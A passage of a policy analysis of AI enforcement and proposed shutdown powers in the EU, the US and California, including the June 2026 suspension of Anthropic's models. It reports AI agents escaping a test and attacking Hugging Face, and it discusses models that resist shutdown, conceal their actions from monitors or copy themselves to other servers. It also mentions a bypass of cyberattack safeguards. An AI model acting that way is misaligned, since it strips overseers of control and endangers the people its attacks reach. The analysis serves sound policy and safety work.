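The milder version is easier to adopt, but a provider might doubt that the promise would be kept after a public scandal. Either version should also require the provider to correct the fault. Neither would prevent a prosecutor in Paris or Florida from bringing charges.

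### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026, and on August 29 the Commission sent its first formal requests for information. According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered safety and security and reportedly went to some of the most advanced developers, while another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Cornelißen reports that by September 10 the EU's cybersecurity agency was also testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Such tests raise the chance that a regulator will find a fault before the developer admits it.

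On September 11, the day researchers revealed the RubyGems attack, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier warned that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". He also said incident reports had to be precise about the measures a provider planned to take.

Ayres and Braithwaite's argument about very harsh powers applies to the threat of a recall. Recalling a widely used model would disrupt many businesses that had done nothing wrong, so providers may doubt that the Commission would do it. Restricting one version or one risky feature would be easier to justify, and therefore a more believable threat. The threat of a recall could also discourage developers from reporting incidents that nobody else knows about, so the Commission should say that prompt reporting and an effective fix will normally make a recall unnecessary.

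The Commission has also drafted procedural rules for the AI Office's cases against systems, covering access to the case file and time limits for penalties. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) broadly supports the rules, but asks for stronger protection for third parties who give the Commission information and equal treatment of the parties on time limits. Protecting third parties matters more than equal time limits when faults are hidden, because former employees and outside researchers may be the only people willing to reveal them.

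The time limits on penalties slightly favour early correction. The AI Office has five years to impose a penalty, but for a continuing violation the five years begin only when the violation ends. A company that leaves a fault in place can therefore be penalised for longer.

Most of the rules for high-risk systems, including the duty to correct them under article 20, don't apply yet. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for most of these systems and August 2, 2028 for those in regulated products. Until then, authorities can still act against other dangerous systems, because the procedure for ordering corrections and recalls also covers prohibited systems and risky ones that break the transparency rules (passage of the Act reproduced by Springlex, 2024).

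The postponement may also give some companies a reason to avoid thorough repairs. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules take effect generally has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. An ordinary patch probably wouldn't count, but rebuilding the emergency-call software around a safer model might. Its provider could then face the full cost of complying with the Act because it chose the better fix. The Commission could prevent this by stating that a design change made only to remove a danger doesn't count as significant.

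## The suspension of Anthropic's models and the shutdown powers proposed in the United States

In June 2026, the US government forced two of Anthropic's AI models off the market. It used an export-control order because no American law dealt specifically with stopping AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, obeyed within hours, and the government didn't fine it for any past fault. In September, a European Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could recall AI models in extreme cases.

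### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Perez recounts that Anthropic had released its newest model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5 had some safeguards removed and went only to a small group of network defenders and infrastructure providers, under a programme run with the government. Claude Fable 5, which became public on June 9, was the same model with classifiers, which are filters that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

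On Friday, June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were American, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

An outside organisation had told the government it could bypass the safeguards against using Fable 5 for cyberattacks. Japan Today reported that several media outlets had identified the organisation as Amazon. The government gave the bypass as its reason and cited national security, but it disclosed no specific finding about the danger.

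Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the bypass. The government had loosened its restrictions on Mythos 5 by June 26, and Anthropic relaunched Fable 5 worldwide on July 1, 19 days after the order. ChatGPT had taken 29 days to return to Italy. The suspension ended once Anthropic had corrected the fault, which suggests that its purpose was mainly remedial. Anthropic had strong reasons to hurry, because the government already knew about the fault and the company was losing business each day of the suspension.

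### What Anthropic risked by refusing

It isn't clear what penalty Anthropic would have faced for disobeying. Perez notes that the directive is unpublished and its legal basis unstated. President Trump's executive order on AI, signed a week earlier, didn't provide that basis, and it expressly did not authorise compulsory approval of new models.

The directive may have rested on the main export-control statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. If so, a wilful violation could have brought a fine of up to $1 million and, for the individuals responsible, up to 20 years in prison. These are delay penalties in the earlier model. American export rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, which would explain why the directive covered Anthropic's own staff.

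The government also obtained a delay without any clear legal threat. Later in June, OpenAI held back its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, though under protest. According to Perez, the request relied on voluntary agreements between the government and AI companies. But the government had just taken a competitor's models off the market, which probably made the request harder to refuse.

### Objections to the order

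Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and already known, that the software vulnerabilities it exposed were minor, and that other public models had similar abilities. It also said that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

The lack of harm is a weak objection because a government should act before a cyberattack happens. The point about other models is stronger, since suspending Fable 5 gave very little protection if attackers could get the same help elsewhere. Outsiders can't determine whether they could because the government never published its evidence.

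The order was also poorly matched to the fault. It left Americans free to use the bypass, and they were stopped only because Anthropic could not check users' nationality. It also covered Mythos 5, whose approved users already had a version with fewer safeguards and therefore gained little from a way around Fable 5's safeguards. A narrower order could have kept Fable 5 running while Anthropic blocked more cybersecurity requests.

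The procedure's critics included Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours AI regulation, which said the government shouldn't make such decisions "impulsively" or through "political favoritism". The suspicion of favouritism arose partly because the Trump administration was in a dispute with Anthropic and had terminated its government contracts. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said a functioning administration would simply have asked for more tests or safeguards before the release. Martin Varsavsky, an entrepreneur, complained that any start-up building advanced models was now at the government's mercy.

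The investor Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, defended the directive. Dean Ball, another former Trump adviser, accused such defenders of intellectual dishonesty because they had fiercely attacked the Biden administration's attempts at regulation.

The episode may also discourage developers from reporting faults they find themselves. Suppose a similar suspension would cost a developer $100 million, and the government has a 30% chance of hearing about a bypass from somebody else. Leaving aside the cost of the fix, the developer would lose $30 million on average by staying silent, compared with $100 million by reporting the bypass. A developer that could patch the bypass quietly would have even less reason to tell the government.

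### Three proposals for a shutdown power

Two bills in the U.S. House of Representatives would give federal officials a defined power to stop AI models. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representative Ted Lieu introduced as H.R. 9917, would give it to the Secretary of Homeland Security. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced, would give it to the Secretary of Commerce.

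The text of Lieu's bill is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, so the disclosure can't have prompted the bill. Obernolte's text is dated July 22, the day after the disclosure. Both bills went to committee. According to Perez, Congress had not enacted a system for stopping AI by early October.

California is considering a similar power. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have made the largest developers build a "kill switch". *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (CalMatters, 2026) reports that he asked state agencies in September 2026 to work out how to require one. Their report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California,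 2026).

These recommendations have no legal force. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* notes that legislators can propose bills when they return on December 7. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to work quickly with them. AVERI, an AI auditing nonprofit, urged Newsom to call a special session or act under existing powers, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* notes that California currently has no authority to order this kind of immediate shutdown, so existing powers probably won't be enough for the shutdown proposal.

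### When officials could step in

Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary can issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. One kind is unintended behaviour by a model that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. The other kinds don't require any injury or damage:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the model down
- concealment by the model of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown system
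- a loss of control, in which the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend

This covers more than California's current reporting law, which counts a loss of control only if somebody is hurt. But the Secretary couldn't have used it against Fable 5 merely because someone had demonstrated a bypass.

The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The exclusion sensibly lets developers provoke bad behaviour in a laboratory without triggering an emergency. However, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, after leaving the controlled environment. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, but it doesn't define "other structured testing", so a developer could argue that the exclusion covers an escape from a test.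 Congress could fix this by limiting the exclusion to behaviour that stays inside the test.

For dangers that haven't yet led to an incident, the Kill Switch Act relies on graduated measures, which should match how severe and immediate the risk is. A company might slow a model down, disable one of its abilities, suspend it or shut it down. It might also move services that depend on the model to a backup or an earlier version. Graduated measures would have suited Fable 5, since Anthropic could have disabled the risky ability and kept the rest. But under the bill, the Secretary only has to consider requiring companies to be able to take them.

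The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce act before any harm occurs if the Secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An order can cover a model's training and internal use as well as its public release, and can be limited to particular users, purposes or ways of reaching the model. The threshold is high enough that an AI agent that breaks into one company's servers may be out of its developer's control without meeting it.

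California's proposal covers that situation better. Officials could act on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, but they would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* explains that the developer would be responsible for containing a fault first. The state would intervene only if the developer failed or refused, and would order a complete shutdown only as a last resort.

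Letting the developer act first is reasonable, because it knows the system best and can usually stop it fastest. But this could waste time if officials have to prove that the developer has failed to act. A law could avoid this delay by giving the developer a fixed number of hours to act.

### Challenging an order and ending it

All three proposals let a company contest an order while the model stays off, but they differ in how quickly the company gets a decision and in what must happen before the model can be turned back on.

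| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | California's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First challenge | A petition to the Secretary within 48 hours, with a decision within five days | A request for a hearing within 10 days, with a decision within 30 days | A challenge in court |
| Going to court | Within 60 days of the order | Generally only after a final order | The developer can seek a temporary injunction |
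| Does a challenge suspend the order? | A petition to the Secretary doesn't | No, unless the court decides otherwise | No, unless the court grants an injunction |
| When the order ends | No specific rule | When the company meets the stated conditions or the risk passes, or when the order lapses | When the imminent danger has passed |

Under the Kill Switch Act, a company's petition is denied if the Secretary doesn't answer it within five days. The company therefore knows when it will have a decision, but it might never learn why the Secretary rejected its argument.

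The Act deals well with evidence. A company that receives an emergency order must preserve the model's weights and telemetry (recorded data about how the model ran), warn users, and confirm that it has carried out the order. The government must then verify this independently. Once an order was in force, the duty to preserve records would help prevent a loss like OpenAI's accidental deletion of its agents' messages. A letter like the one X sent Indonesia about Grok would not be enough, because the government would have to make its own check.

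The FRONTIER Act has more thorough rules for restarting a model. The Secretary usually begins with a provisional order, which lasts at most 45 days, and can replace it with a final order of 90 days. Renewing a final order requires a new finding based on current facts. Each order must state what would end it and describe any correction that would remove the danger. The company can apply to have the order lifted and must get an answer within 14 days. These rules would address much of Perez's complaint that laws on stopping AI neglect how to restart it.

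The bill's weakness is that a company can't challenge a provisional order in court until a final one replaces it, except on constitutional grounds. Anthropic's suspension lasted 19 days, so a similar order could begin and end without a judge considering whether it was justified. California's temporary injunction would be a better safeguard against a mistaken or politically motivated order.

The FRONTIER Act would also stop federal officials, including the president, from using any other law to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This rule seems to answer the criticism of the June directive. But officials could avoid it by giving a different reason, such as keeping sensitive technology from foreign users.

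### Fines, prison and time to correct

The Kill Switch Act sets fines of up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company must report an incident within 15 days of learning of it, so a company that reports 15 days late could owe $30 million. If it ignored an emergency order for 30 days, it could owe $600 million.

The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the technology. For the smallest of these, the $20 million fine is about 15 times a day's revenue, and hardly any would choose to pay it. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day and might afford the fine for a while. The government would then need a court to enforce the order, which the bill also allows.

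Under the FRONTIER Act, the fine for disobeying an emergency order is up to $10 million per violation per day. Anyone who wilfully violates an order, or directs others to, can also go to prison for up to ten years. This is an order-first rule, but prosecutors don't have to show that the refusal had serious consequences, as they do in China. The threat of prison may influence managers whose company can easily pay the fine.

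Almost all the penalties in the Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act are for failing to prepare, report, cooperate or obey. Neither act punishes a developer merely because its model turned out to be dangerous, so the penalties mainly increase *D* and leave *F* unchanged. Private claims and general state laws would still give developers some reason to worry about admitting a fault.

A company that breaks the Kill Switch Act can reduce its fine by disclosing the violation voluntarily. The Secretary has to consider disclosure and the company's efforts to comply, but the bill sets no fixed discount, so a company can't calculate how much it would save by confessing, as is also the case under the European Union's AI Act.

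The bill's 30-day cure is more predictable. A trivial violation, or a technical defect that causes a violation, doesn't count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. If engineers find that a model's shutdown control fails on some servers and repair it in three weeks, the company owes no penalty. This gives the company a clear reason to look for such defects and fix them promptly. However, it doesn't have to tell anyone about the defect, so other companies with the same problem may not learn of it.

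Read literally, the cure provision also applies to emergency orders. If a company couldn't carry out an order because its shutdown control was broken, it could repair the control within 30 days and owe no penalty, even though a dangerous model kept running in the meantime. Congress could prevent this by excluding emergency orders from the provision.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary must give a company notice and a chance to correct the danger before issuing a provisional order, unless there is no time. In the earlier example, a developer that reported a bypass would lose $100 million to a suspension. If it could finish the fix during the notice period, it would pay only for the fix. This may encourage honesty more than a discount on fines, because the main cost for both Anthropic and Cruise came from having to stop. The notice period can't help when the danger is too urgent to wait,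 and a developer might not know in advance whether officials will decide that it is.

### Who else would learn of a fault

The FRONTIER Act also makes faults harder to hide. The largest developers must hire a licensed independent organisation to assess their safety measures and report at least every six months. Each report goes to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't negotiate the findings before the government sees them. The developer then has 14 days to tell the assessors how it will respond to any corrections they recommend, and the assessors have a week to judge whether that response is adequate.

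Assessors who find an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. They can lose their licence if models they approved prove unsafe, unless they had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction. This gives them a reason to report faults even when their client would prefer that they didn't.

A developer that denies the assessors access or misleads the government can be fined up to $1 million a day. The bill doesn't expressly set a fine for rejecting a recommended correction, although later regulations could make some corrections compulsory. Until then, a developer could comply with the assessment rules by explaining why it won't make the change.

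California's proposal would also make problems more likely to be discovered. It would protect contractors and former employees who reveal them, and shorten the time limit for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. CalMatters reports that officials might assign auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose them. Rif Saurous of METR had told a California Senate hearing that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies.

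Developers might be less candid in their incident reports if prosecutors can use them. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and any state attorney general can choose to receive these reports. The attorneys general of Florida and California are already suing OpenAI. The bill exempts the independent assessments from freedom of information requests, but a developer may be more worried about prosecutors than about journalists.

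After a shutdown, California's emergency services office would investigate the order, identify lessons and update its safety guidance. Witnesses would want to know whether prosecutors could use what they say, the same problem that arises in air accident investigations.

The FRONTIER Act could also undermine California's plan. It would bar states from imposing new transparency, independent audit and incident reporting duties on developers, but its list of forbidden subjects doesn't include shutdown orders. California might therefore have the power to stop a model but lack the reports it needs to decide when to use it.

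### Why most harmful systems kept running

Perez's study suggests that many failures to stop harmful AI have little to do with fines. In roughly 80% of its 1,213 incidents, nobody stopped the system. For cases where a stop had been possible, the study examined whether the legal authority or the technical capacity to stop the system was missing.

The missing element was mostly legal or institutional when an AI system spread false information or caused economic or social damage, and mostly technical for physical harm and AI agents. An agent may run on several companies' computers at once, so stopping it in one place can leave it active in another.

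These results don't rule out fear of punishment as a cause of delay. A regulator may lack the authority to stop a chatbot, but the company that runs it rarely needs anyone's permission. If the company leaves it running, the reason could be profit, ignorance or reluctance to admit a fault. Dividing the causes into authority and capacity can't separate these motives. The division does suggest that many dangerous systems would keep running even if penalties were reduced, because nobody outside the company could order a shutdown or because a shutdown wasn't technically possible.

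The figures miss quiet fixes, and they may also contain coding errors. The two language models that coded the incidents came from different laboratories, but models trained on similar material can make the same mistake. Deciding whether somebody could have stopped a system also means imagining events that didn't happen. The 80% figure doesn't mean that four in five harmful systems should have been shut down, because a shutdown does little about some harms. For example, switching off the program that made a fake video doesn't remove the copies people have already shared.

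Authority and a working switch aren't always enough either, because someone also has to recognise the danger and feel responsible for acting on it. In February 2026 a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes, and none pressed the marked stop button, although anyone was allowed to. He died ten days later. Cruise's managers could likewise have taken their cars off the road the morning after the collision.

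Perez's survey of forty AI governance instruments covers the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Even rules that require a stop button rarely specify who may press it, when they should, or what counts as a safe state afterwards. The study proposes a duty to maintain the ability to stop an AI agent at every point where someone could halt it. It also proposes giving authorities emergency power over the infrastructure agents run on, and access to the evidence they need to decide.

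A fine imposed after an agent escapes can't create a shutdown switch that nobody built, so penalties for missing technical controls have to apply before anything goes wrong. The Kill Switch Act's general fine of $2 million a day could apply to a company just for lacking the required controls. California would go further by having independent experts regularly test whether a model can resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. According to Al Bayan, California's report acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers would be hard to disable.

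Better controls would also make a suspension less disruptive. Anthropic had to cut off every user in June because it couldn't separate foreigners from Americans. The Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use. A developer with those controls could block people using a bypass and leave everyone else connected, so it would lose less by reporting the fault to the government.
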